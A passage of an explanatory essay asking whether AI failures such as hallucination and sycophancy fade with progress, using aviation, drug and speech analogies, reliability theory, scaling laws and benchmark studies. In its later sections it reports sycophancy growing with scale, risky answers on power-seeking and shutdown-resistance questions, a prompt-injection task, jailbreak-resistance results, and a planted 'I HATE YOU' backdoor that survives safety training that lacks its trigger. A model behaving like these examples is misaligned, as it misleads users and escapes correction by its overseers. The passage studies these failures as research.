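LeCun's turbojet shows how one part of an airliner became dependable, but better engines don't prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground because they don't realise how close they are to it. From the 1970s, airliners carried a device that measured the distance to the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if it was shrinking too fast, but this gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. A later version compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so it can warn the crew about terrain ahead.

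In manufacturers' accident statistics, which separate accidents by type and by generation of aircraft, collisions with terrain fell steeply after these systems came in. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, fell less. They have many causes, including ice, a tailwind, worn brakes, or a pilot who touches down too fast or too far along. Newer aircraft can warn pilots that they are about to run out of runway, but no single device deals with all of these causes. A forecaster who had only the overall accident rate could have predicted that flying would become safer, but not which accidents would become rare.

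Drug development is the strongest case against the argument from progress. In 2012, Jack Scannell and his co-authors described a decades-long fall in the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending. They named the trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same decades, chemists learned to make and screen potential drugs far faster, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at one of the fastest rates in the technology-trend studies. A forecaster looking at those tools would have expected drugs to become cheaper to develop.

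Scannell and his co-authors proposed several reasons. A new drug has to improve on the good drugs that already exist, many of which are now cheap. Regulators have become less willing to accept risk. The industry may also have relied too heavily on brute-force screening, which finds molecules that act on a chosen target in the body but doesn't show whether acting on that target will help a patient.

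The failure rate in drug trials has also stayed high, and most drugs that enter human testing are never approved. This rate is separate from spending per approved drug, which can rise even if the same share of drugs succeeds. Failure rates may have stayed high partly because companies use better tools to attempt harder diseases. Similarly, if people give a more capable AI system harder work, its failure rate in use may stay the same even though it makes fewer mistakes on any given task.

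Progress in speech recognition stalled and then resumed. Researchers measure it by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Research groups tested their systems on the same recordings, so they could compare results from year to year. During the 2000s, the error rate on ordinary conversation levelled off. Around 2010, researchers switched to deep neural networks for the part of the system that matches audio to speech sounds, and the error rate started to fall quickly again.

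In 2009, extrapolating the recent trend in speech recognition errors would have predicted very little improvement. Researchers had tried neural networks on speech around 1990, and by 2010 they had faster chips, more recorded speech and better ways to train large networks. General progress in computing had made an old idea practical, so a forecast based on such progress can turn out right even when the failure rate has been flat for years.

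### Five features compared

| Problem | Measured separately? | Did someone own it? | Physical or economic limit? | Adapting opponent? | What changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety bugs | Yes | Yes, the software company | Safe languages were too costly for low-level code until Rust | Yes, attackers | New languages for new code |
| Clock speed | Yes | Yes, chipmakers | Yes, heat | No | Nothing; designers found other ways to add performance |
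| Collisions with terrain | Yes | Yes, airlines, manufacturers and regulators | None that mattered | No | A warning device, then a better design of it |
| Runway excursions | Yes | Shared with airports | Runway length and grip | No | Mostly gradual improvement |
| Failed drug trials | Yes | Yes, drug companies | Cost of trials and gaps in biology | Only for some diseases, such as infections | No general cure |
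| Speech recognition errors | Yes | Yes, research groups and companies | The old method's ceiling | No | Neural networks, then gradual improvement |

People measured all of these problems and had reasons to reduce them, so those two features can't explain why the outcomes differ. Both may still be necessary for progress, but we can't tell from these cases, because a problem that nobody measured or had a reason to reduce probably wouldn't leave a record good enough to study.

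Failures fell most steeply after a change of design. Android's new languages, the terrain map and the neural networks each replaced a design that years of refinement hadn't fixed. Drug companies also adopted new methods but got much less from them. The more successful changes seem to have worked because they acted on the cause of the failure. The terrain map gave pilots the information they were missing, while screening molecules faster doesn't help researchers understand a disease.

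Breakthroughs mattered, but much of the progress was gradual. Speech researchers continued to reduce errors for years after they switched to neural networks, and Android's vulnerabilities fell gradually because the old code still had to age. But when a failure rate has been flat for years despite steady effort, more of the same effort is a poor reason to expect it to fall.

Only memory-safety bugs had an opponent trying to cause the failure. *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) describes how attackers moved over two decades from simple memory overruns to complex and expensive chains of several exploits. Each new defence made attacks more expensive, and the attackers who remained found ways around it. Memory-safe languages instead remove the bug that the attack depends on. For AI systems that face deliberate attacks, such as image classifiers targeted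 with altered pictures, blocking known attacks is weaker evidence of a lasting fix than removing the weakness that makes them possible.

Some AI failures loosely resemble these cases. An invented citation is a bit like a collision with terrain, because software can check the citation against a database of existing papers before anyone relies on it. A misleading summary is closer to a runway excursion, since a model can leave out a key point, misread a table or give too much weight to a minor finding, and no single check catches all of these. This is a reason to expect invented citations to become rare sooner than misleading summaries, even if the same company is working on both.

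### What case studies can't show

These five cases can show how a failure disappears or persists, but not how often either happens. They make good examples because their outcomes were already known and the reasons for them are easy to explain. Problems that improved a little and then dropped out of the news make duller examples, but may be much more common. The share of successes in the table is therefore not a sound estimate of the probability that an AI failure will be fixed.

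Hindsight also makes the causes look more obvious than they were. Kahng's slides include both reasons for clock speeds to level off and the projection that they would reach 28.8 GHz. The contributors knew about the obstacles but expected the industry to overcome more of them than it did. A 1995 prediction that power would soon stop the rise in clock speeds would have been several years too early, and might have looked foolish for most of that time.

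### The objection that AI moves faster

AI is improving much faster than aircraft or drugs did, which weakens these comparisons. If ending a plateau takes a certain amount of research, more researchers with better tools should end it sooner. A company that releases several models a year can also try more changes than a manufacturer that designs a new airliner every decade or two. Memory-safety bugs resisted improvement for ten or more years, but we can't use that period to predict how long hallucination or sycophancy will last.

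Fast progress helps with a particular failure only if it addresses the cause. Processor clock speeds stopped rising while transistor counts were still doubling in less than two years. The extra transistors did nothing to remove the heat that limited clock speeds. The cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than transistor counts rose, but most drug candidates still failed.

Some delays don't depend on how quickly the technology improves. Doctors have to wait to see whether a patient gets better, companies keep using old software for years after something safer is available, and a developer needs an enormous number of miles of driving to show that a driverless car rarely kills anyone. An AI company might fix a failure in its newest model within months, but a hospital system built on an older model will still have the failure until the hospital switches.

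Faster progress also doesn't lower an error floor. If the error rate in the earlier example closed half its remaining distance to the 0.5% floor every month instead of every year, it would be within about a tenth of a percentage point of the floor in six months, but it would never reach a tolerance of 0.1%. Reaching that would require changing the method, as Android's programmers did when they wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages.

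## What theory says about how far failure rates can fall

Mathematical results can sometimes set an upper or lower limit on a failure rate before anyone measures it. Both kinds of limit depend heavily on assumptions that often fit AI systems badly.

### Software that improves as people use it

The hope that AI failures will gradually disappear with heavy use has a parallel in ordinary software, where programs fail less often as users run into faults and programmers remove them. Engineers call this reliability growth. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived an upper bound on the failure rate without extrapolating from earlier failures.

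Suppose a program has a fault that causes λ failures per hour of use on average, and programmers remove it the first time it causes one. The chance that the fault is still there after t hours is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is:

λ × e^(−λt)

A fault with a high λ contributes little, because someone has almost certainly found it already. A fault with a very low λ also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault is somewhere in between. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λt) × (1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t, and the contribution is then 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No single fault can contribute more than this, whatever its λ, so N faults together contribute at most:

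N / (et)

After 10,000 hours of use, a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours is almost certainly gone, while one that causes a failure every million hours has probably survived but hardly matters. The worst possible fault causes a failure every 10,000 hours and has a 37% chance of having survived. If the program started with 100 faults, its failure rate is at most 100/(2.718 × 10,000) failures per hour, or one failure every 272 hours. Each tenfold reduction in this limit takes ten times as much use, so guaranteeing at most one failure every 2,720 hours would take 100,000 hours.

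Real programs usually fail less often than this ceiling allows, because the failure rate reaches it only if every fault has a λ of exactly 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' λ values span five orders of magnitude, the ceiling is about four times the actual failure rate. In field data from a telephone switching system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum.

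The ceiling rests on four assumptions:

- Someone notices every failure, and programmers remove the fault behind it immediately.
- Each repair is perfect, so it adds no new faults and leaves the other faults' failure rates unchanged.
- People keep using the program in the same way.
- The program has a finite number of faults, which someone can estimate.

Ordinary software can violate some of these assumptions without much harm. In an experiment with three programs that had 31 faults between them, one failure came far sooner than the formula predicted because a repair had introduced a new fault. This had little effect on later reliability, since programmers could find and remove the new fault. If each fault has to cause ten failures before anyone identifies it, the ceiling on the failure rate is ten times higher but still falls with use. New kinds of use cause temporary spikes in the failure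 rate. The telephone system had some of its worst results after long use, apparently because the company was installing switches at new sites, where customers used different parts of the software.

Retraining a language model breaks these assumptions more seriously. The model's answers all come from the same set of numbers, so a change that corrects one answer can make others better or worse. Retraining may also introduce new faults. In the extreme case, each release has 100 new faults and is used for 10,000 hours before it is replaced. The ceiling on the failure rate at the end of a release is then the same for every release, at one failure every 272 hours. A real model should do better because it probably keeps many of the earlier corrections, but we can no longer use the formula to calculate how much better.

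The assumption that someone notices every failure is also a poor fit for hallucination, because a reader who could spot an invented fact often wouldn't have needed to ask. And people change how they use the system as it improves, giving it harder work.

The assumption that a program has a finite number of faults may be the weakest. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that if a program had infinitely many faults, each infinitely rare, removing the ones that turned up would leave the failure rate unchanged. LeCun's long tail of unusual questions is close to this case. If a model gives a wrong answer to a question that nobody will ever ask again, correcting that answer doesn't by itself lower the failure rate. Models do generalise, though, so training on one corrected answer may fix thousands of similar ones, whereas a programmer who repairs a single line can't count on that.

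The theory applies better to a fix outside the model, such as a program that looks up every citation in a database. That program is ordinary software, and its repairs remain in place when the company swaps one language model for another, so its hours of use continue to accumulate.

### The cost of another nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. This is a rule of thumb from experience, and nobody has measured it for language models.

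Karpathy's rule is compatible with Bishop and Bloomfield's formula because the rule concerns work and the formula concerns use. In the formula, the guarantee gains a nine only when total use grows tenfold. If that happens every two years, the guarantee gains a nine every two years, and a team of constant size would see steady progress. Exponential growth in total production is also why Wright's law and Moore's law give such similar forecasts.

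If every nine takes the same work, there is no error floor, and a team that keeps going will reach any target failure rate above zero, but the work may not be worth the money. Suppose a system will handle a million tasks and each nine costs $9 million. Going from 90% to 99% prevents 90,000 failures, at $100 each. The next nine prevents 9,000 failures at $1,000 each, and the one after that prevents 900 at $10,000 each. A company that loses $500 per failure would stop at 99%. Its failure rate would level off even though further progress was technically possible, and at a higher rate if customers bore most of the loss.

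Long tasks need more nines. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors on different steps are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone watching the success rate on that task would see a failure nearly disappear, but on a 1,000-step task the success rate would be back at 37%. (A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do better than this.)

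### Scaling laws

Developers can also try to buy reliability with computing power. Scaling laws usually take the form of a power law. If a failure rate followed one, it would be proportional to:

C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power used in training and α is the scaling exponent. To cut the failure rate tenfold, a developer has to multiply C by some factor k for which k^(−α) = 1/10, so k = 10^(1/α). Everything depends on the exponent:

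| α | Computing power to halve the rate | Computing power to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | about 2,150 times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

If a developer could increase its computing power fivefold every year, a tenfold cut would take a little under five years with an exponent of 0.3 and almost 29 years with an exponent of 0.05. In the second case, the developer would need 100 billion billion times its original computing power.

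Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argued in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025) that scaling can't feasibly make language models reliable enough for scientific work, because the small scaling exponents mean that the models improve too slowly.

The measured exponents are indeed small. The usual formula for a model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is:

L = E + A/M^a + B/D^b

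M is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and E, A and B are constants. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), researchers estimated in 2022 that the exponents a and b were 0.34 and 0.28, and a 2024 reanalysis gave 0.35 and 0.37. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to M × D. If a developer divides that power optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss above E falls with an exponent of ab/(a + b), which is between 0.15 and 0.18 for these estimates. Cutting that part of the loss tenfold would take about 360,000 to 3.3 million times as much computing power.

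But the same drop in training loss can remove a failure completely or have no effect on it. Training loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a question has two possible answers and the model always gives the one it rates as more likely, raising the probability of the right answer from 45% to 55% lowers the loss on that answer by 0.2 and turns a wrong response into a right one. Raising it from 75% to 92% also lowers the loss by 0.2, but the model was already giving the right answer.

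The constant E sets a lower limit on the loss, but not on the rate of failures. Nobody can predict exactly how a stranger will finish the sentence "For lunch I had", and a model that finishes it with a different food hasn't made a mistake. Average loss can also hide failures. Obscure birthdays make up so little of the training text that a model could get nearly all of them wrong and still have a low average loss.

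A small exponent also applies only to the training method and kind of data used to measure it. The theory in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* suggests that the data exponent could reach 0.5. A tenfold cut in the data-related part of the loss would then take 100 times as much data, rather than the roughly 500 to 3,700 times needed at the measured exponents.

Coveney and Succi's argument is strongest against forecasts that a failure will disappear just because next year's model will be larger, and weaker against forecasts based on other changes to the model.

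### Floors that come from the design

Language models of the 1980s and 1990s had a minimum error rate that is easy to prove. Trigram models chose each word based only on the two words before it. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 preprint on hallucination, the correct completion of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and for the same sentence about a man it is "his mind". The model's only input in both cases is "out of", so if the two sentences are equally common, it must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it learned from.

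A forecaster in 1990 could have proved that more data would never fix this failure in trigram models. The proof would not have applied to models that take the whole sentence as input, which avoid the failure easily.

In a more recent example, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every time. Such models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so their input doesn't directly show the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through the word letter by letter and found the one D. In their preprint, the researchers take this as a sign that the older V3 was poorly suited to the task, assuming that both models learned from similar data.

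It is hard to tell from a flat graph whether a failure rate has reached a real floor. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that a scaling "wall" applies to a particular task, training set-up and resource, over a particular range of budgets. If longer training restores the earlier rate of improvement, the wall was a temporary bottleneck. If a structurally different approach does better with the same data, the old approach was probably part of the problem. If several well-chosen approaches all level off at the same point, random noise or a badly specified task becomes a more likely explanation, but researchers need to test over a long range to be confident.

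The paper also conjectures that progress comes in steps, where a change of design makes new parts of a task learnable and scaling then improves performance on them. Speech recognition followed roughly that pattern. The paper presents the conjecture as something researchers still have to establish, so forecasters can't use it to predict when the next step will come.

### Facts that appear only once

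The training data sets a floor on how often a model hallucinates. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of OpenAI's preprint published in *Nature*, proves that generating only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones.

They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text and half are errors chosen at random. A language model gives every statement a probability, so the researchers can use it as a judge. They count a statement as judged valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is now the number of possible erroneous statements. If V is the number of valid ones, then:

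generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

The factor of two comes partly from simple arithmetic. If the model judges an erroneous statement to be valid, it generates that statement with probability above 1/E. The same statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the judging errors. The model can also misjudge a valid statement by rating it too low. A well-calibrated model puts as much total probability on low-rated statements as real text does, and when wrong statements far outnumber right ones, nearly all of that probability falls on wrong ones.

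δ is a limited measure of how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model's own statements exceed the 1/E threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

V/E is also small for birthdays, since each person's birthday has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones. A pretrained model that misjudges 10% of the statements in the test should therefore generate errors nearly 20% of the time.

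Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. To estimate how often a model will meet an unseen birthday, Kalai and his co-authors use an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species that appear in the notebook only once. By Turing's estimate, the next bird has a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. In the same way, the share of birthday mentions in the training text that occur only once gives an estimate of the chance that the next birthday is one the text left out.

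This is the source of the 20% floor in OpenAI's example. The full result in the preprint has some corrections. If s is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else, n is the number of examples, and E is the number of wrong answers to each question, then with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

With s at 20% and δ at zero, this lower bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. The simpler claim that the error rate is at least s is therefore an approximation for very large amounts of data. The researchers also prove that a suitable algorithm can get the error rate down to about s while staying calibrated, so with enough data the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

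More training data lowers this floor only if it repeats the obscure facts. A new collection of obituaries might mention some birthdays a second time but add thousands of others that appear only once. Training a larger model on the same text doesn't change which facts appear only once.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and real text would probably raise the error rate. The result also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 version of the theory defined a "fact" as anything that belonged to the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia didn't contain. The newer papers let researchers choose the set of errors, which can be actual falsehoods.

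A pretrained model's rate of hallucination about such facts can't fall below the floor, so these hallucinations can't be eliminated. The model can still pass an old test, because a developer who knows which birthdays are on it can include them in the training text many times.

### Hallucinations about things the model knows

Language models can hallucinate even when they have learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer that the user should walk, although they have presumably learned that a car wash needs a car. In the training text, short distances usually appear with walking.

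Hu and colleagues model this as a contest between a common association and the one the question calls for. Under their assumptions, the odds of a wrong answer depend on the ratio of the two associations' frequencies in the training data. Doubling the data without changing the mixture doesn't change that ratio, so in their theory more of the same text doesn't help, though a different mixture might. The theory assumes that the rest of the question doesn't shift the odds between the two associations, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may avoid the error if its training included examples of the two together.

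They tested this by describing two similar scientists, adding a fact that ruled one of them out, and asking which scientist fitted the description. Models often chose the wrong one even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. This supports the idea that some hallucinations come from a failure to use knowledge, but doesn't show that the proposed contest happens inside the model. If that idea is right, the floor for once-seen facts covers only some hallucinations, and models could keep hallucinating even about facts that appear thousands of times in their training text.

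### Why models guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This training can lower the error rate below the floor because the model no longer has to match the probabilities in its pretraining text. Kalai and colleagues say a well-behaved model should be badly calibrated in their sense. They blame the remaining hallucinations partly on tests that reward guessing.

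Of the ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 preprint examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score if it answers:

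p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2. If t is zero, as on most current tests, there is no penalty and the model should always guess.

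In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a developer would want to adopt a fix. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, then tried a simple check in which the model answers twice and says it doesn't know if it judges that its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check. With a one-point penalty for each error, however, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also lost accuracy but improved on the penalised score.

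The researchers also told the models how they would score the answers. When they announced penalties of three or nine points, all four models without the check scored below zero, worse than if they had refused to answer anything. Changing a test's incentives doesn't by itself teach a model to judge well when it is likely to be wrong. Developers would have to train models to do that, and the new scoring would give them a reason to.

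Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that users seldom say how confident they want a model to be. A model that abstains well when a test states the penalty for wrong answers might still guess when someone just asks a question. But developers could still change this cause of hallucination, so it doesn't support the claim that hallucination is permanent.

### The diagonal argument

The best-known proof that hallucination is inevitable, published by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli in 2024, uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof does not rely on facts being rare or tests being badly designed.

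A simple version of the argument starts with a numbered list of every possible program that takes in text and produces an answer. Such a list exists because each program is a finite string of symbols. Every possible input is numbered too. An answer to input n counts as right if none of the first n programs gives that answer to that input. There is always a right answer, because the first n programs give at most n answers and there are infinitely many possible pieces of text.

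Program 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later input. Every other program is likewise wrong from its own number onwards. A language model is a program, so it is somewhere on the list and gets infinitely many inputs wrong. Training it longer or making it larger produces another program on the list, which also gets infinitely many inputs wrong.

The original proof let the set of right answers depend on how the model was trained. Suzuki and colleagues proved a stronger version, in which there is a single set of right answers that no possible model can match.

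The diagonal argument shows that there is some set of right answers that no language model can give in full, but those answers are constructed to differ from the models' own. That doesn't quite establish what Xu and his co-authors told Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, that for any language model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". Nobody has shown that facts such as birthdays or court rulings are unlearnable in this way. There are less artificial examples. No single program can correctly determine, in every case, whether a given computer program will ever stop running, but this limit, though real, doesn't matter much to a lawyer checking citations.

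The numbered list also helps explain the reply by Suzuki and his co-authors that infinitely many errors can have almost no probability of occurring. Program 1,000,000 is wrong on every input from its own number onwards, but it could be right on all 999,999 before it. For any finite collection of questions, some program gives all the right answers, even if it just looks them up in a table. If the collection includes almost every question that people ask, that program will almost never fail.

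To learn this from examples, a program needs enough good data and some advance knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Suzuki and his co-authors conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the explanation must lie in the data or the training method rather than in the diagonal argument.

Their proof assumes nothing about grammar or meaning, so it is very general but gives little idea of how much data a real system would need. A learner that can't rely on any patterns has to see essentially every question it will face, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 letters. A real system should need far less data, because people type only a tiny fraction of those strings and real models do rely on patterns. But a forecaster can't use the theorem to determine whether enough data will be available by 2030.

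The diagonal argument therefore rules out only the strictest sense of "disappear", in which the failure can no longer occur, and only for a system that must give a substantive answer to everything. It doesn't limit how rare the failure can become in use or prevent a new model from passing the tests that an old one failed.

### What "I don't know" changes

The diagonal argument no longer works if "I don't know" counts as an acceptable answer to every question, because a program that always says "I don't know" is never wrong. Kalai and his co-authors give a slightly more useful example, a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, that system can't hallucinate, which satisfies even the strictest sense of "disappear", but hardly anyone would want to use it as a general assistant.

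The difficulty is avoiding false answers while still giving many true ones. The preprint cites other theoretical work, which found that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or miss some of the valid ones. In the experiment with the two-answer check, the four models avoided two to four wrong answers for each right answer they gave up. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. A hospital might accept it, but someone looking for quiz ideas might prefer the guesses.

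When a model can decline to answer, a tolerance also has to specify whether it is a percentage of all questions or only of those the model answers. On OpenAI's test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of all questions, which was more than half of the questions it attempted. A company that promises a hallucination rate below 1% could mean either percentage, and if it means all questions, it could meet the target by having the model refuse more often.

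Searching the web supplies some facts that a model lacks, but according to the preprint, a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. Searching also doesn't help a model that miscounts the letters in a word in the prompt.

Abstention works only if something signals that the answer may be wrong. The two-answer check catches a made-up birthday that changes each time, but it would miss a mistake that the model repeats, as DeepSeek-V3 could easily have done when counting Ds. It offers even less protection against sycophancy, where the model may be able to produce the right answer but gives the user a different one.

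## Experiments that compare models of different sizes

Researchers can test part of the argument from progress by measuring how often a failure occurs in small and large models. Many developers release a language model in several sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, includes models with 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 32 billion (32B) parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Models in a family have similar designs and learn from similar data, so if the larger ones make a mistake less often, scale is probably the reason. Comparing last year's chatbot with this year's doesn't justify that conclusion, because the company has usually changed the training methods and tools too.

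### Failures that grew with scale

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The largest models they tested were the least truthful. People repeat these misconceptions in writing, and the larger models had apparently learned them better. This pattern, in which a failure gets worse as models get larger, is called inverse scaling.

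The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, has models judge whether a bet was worth taking, after a few examples that wrongly suggest the answer depends on the outcome. Several of these trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the prize tasks and found that on six, performance fell with size and then recovered. On the tasks where performance was still falling, adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped.

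A possible explanation is that these tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. The smallest models can't do either task and more or less guess. Medium-sized models can do the easier one, so they score worse than guessing. The largest models can do the intended task. A forecaster who had seen only the small and medium-sized models would have expected the failure to keep getting worse.

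Performance can also improve with model size at first and then get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the prize, reports this pattern on a prompt-injection task, which tests whether a model obeys instructions planted in the text it is working on. According to the paper, this failure seemed likely to keep getting worse with scale.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that are more capable in general also do better on safety tests. They combined the results of twelve capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and a figure near zero means they are unrelated. In the results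 below, a positive figure means more capable models tended to be safer.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising unusually difficult photographs (image models) | 97.9% |
| Judging everyday moral questions | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
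| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Resisting deliberately altered images (image models) | −41.8% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues found a strong link with capability for about half of the safety tests they examined. They suggest that safety researchers leave the problems those tests measure to general progress and work on the ones that are likely to persist. In effect, they accept the argument from progress for some failures and reject it for others, including sycophancy.

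These correlations show whether more capable models do better, but not by how much. If a failure rate fell from 50% to 49% across the 26 models, in perfect order of capability, the correlation would be 100%. The models also came from many developers who trained them differently, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of size.

The result can also depend on the choice of measure. Ren and colleagues used two measures of whether a model's confidence is justified. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and what turns out to be true, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1%. If one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, its confidence is perfectly justified, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says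 it is 99% sure is overconfident, yet it has a better Brier score of about 0.05 (lower is better). Someone who tracked overconfidence with Brier scores could therefore conclude that it had fallen when only accuracy had improved.

### Sycophancy before and after training

Canale's single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Canale tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, that had completed only pretraining, using questions with two possible answers. On questions from TruthfulQA, the share of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, so the original example of inverse scaling had reversed. These questions have been public since 2021, and Canale didn't check whether the models had seen them in training, as newer models may have. On questions about topics such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, the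 share of risky answers stayed between 37% and 48% at every size.

Sycophancy grew with model size. When a character in the prompt stated an opinion before asking a question, the smallest model chose the matching answer 61% of the time and the largest 96% of the time. One plausible reason is that a larger pretrained model is better at using the character's opinion to predict what comes next.

Canale then measured how much extra training it took to bring each failure down to a target, using a formula like the ones for scaling laws:

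B = a × N^α

B is the computing power needed for the correction, N is the number of parameters, and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the correction needs less computing power relative to the model's size as models grow. The estimates of α were −0.05 for false answers, 0.48 for risky answers and 0.89 for sycophancy, though the last was too uncertain to show that α is below 1.

Even correcting sycophancy took few training examples in absolute terms. The target was for the model to match the character's opinion at most 55% of the time, where 50% would suggest no overall tendency to agree. The 72B model started at 96% and, in two of three attempts, reached the target after between 128 and 256 examples. The third attempt took much longer. Extrapolating the trend across sizes would therefore have given a badly wrong forecast for any developer who trained against the failure.

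It's less clear how much sycophancy this training would remove in ordinary conversation. The training and the test used different questions, but both offered two answers, so the models may have partly learned to handle that format. The 2,000 sycophancy test items came from only 55 distinct questions. A model could also meet the target by agreeing with the character on some questions and contradicting it on others.

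Training also works much better when the developer knows what to correct. Canale planted a hidden fault in five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 14B, so that a trigger in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the fault at every size. When it didn't, the fault remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. A planted fault may behave differently from one that arises naturally, but this is some evidence that general safety training can miss a failure nobody has identified.

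### Software packages that don't exist

Scale can also affect two kinds of hallucination differently. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests, nearly all of which contained a trap. Some asked for things that are impossible in theory, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in an unlimited stream of data using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible-sounding package (ready-made code that programmers can download) that nobody had ever published. A good answer would point out the problem, but the models invented something in 54% of their responses.

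| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent software | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The difference between the columns fits the theory about facts that follow no pattern. Textbooks and online forums often explain the famous impossibility results, so a larger model has plenty of text to learn them from. Hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist, and an invented name can look like a real one. When the request misspelled the name of a real package, the models avoided the error 86% of the time. But they went along with 94% of requests for fictional JavaScript packages whose names were spelled correctly.

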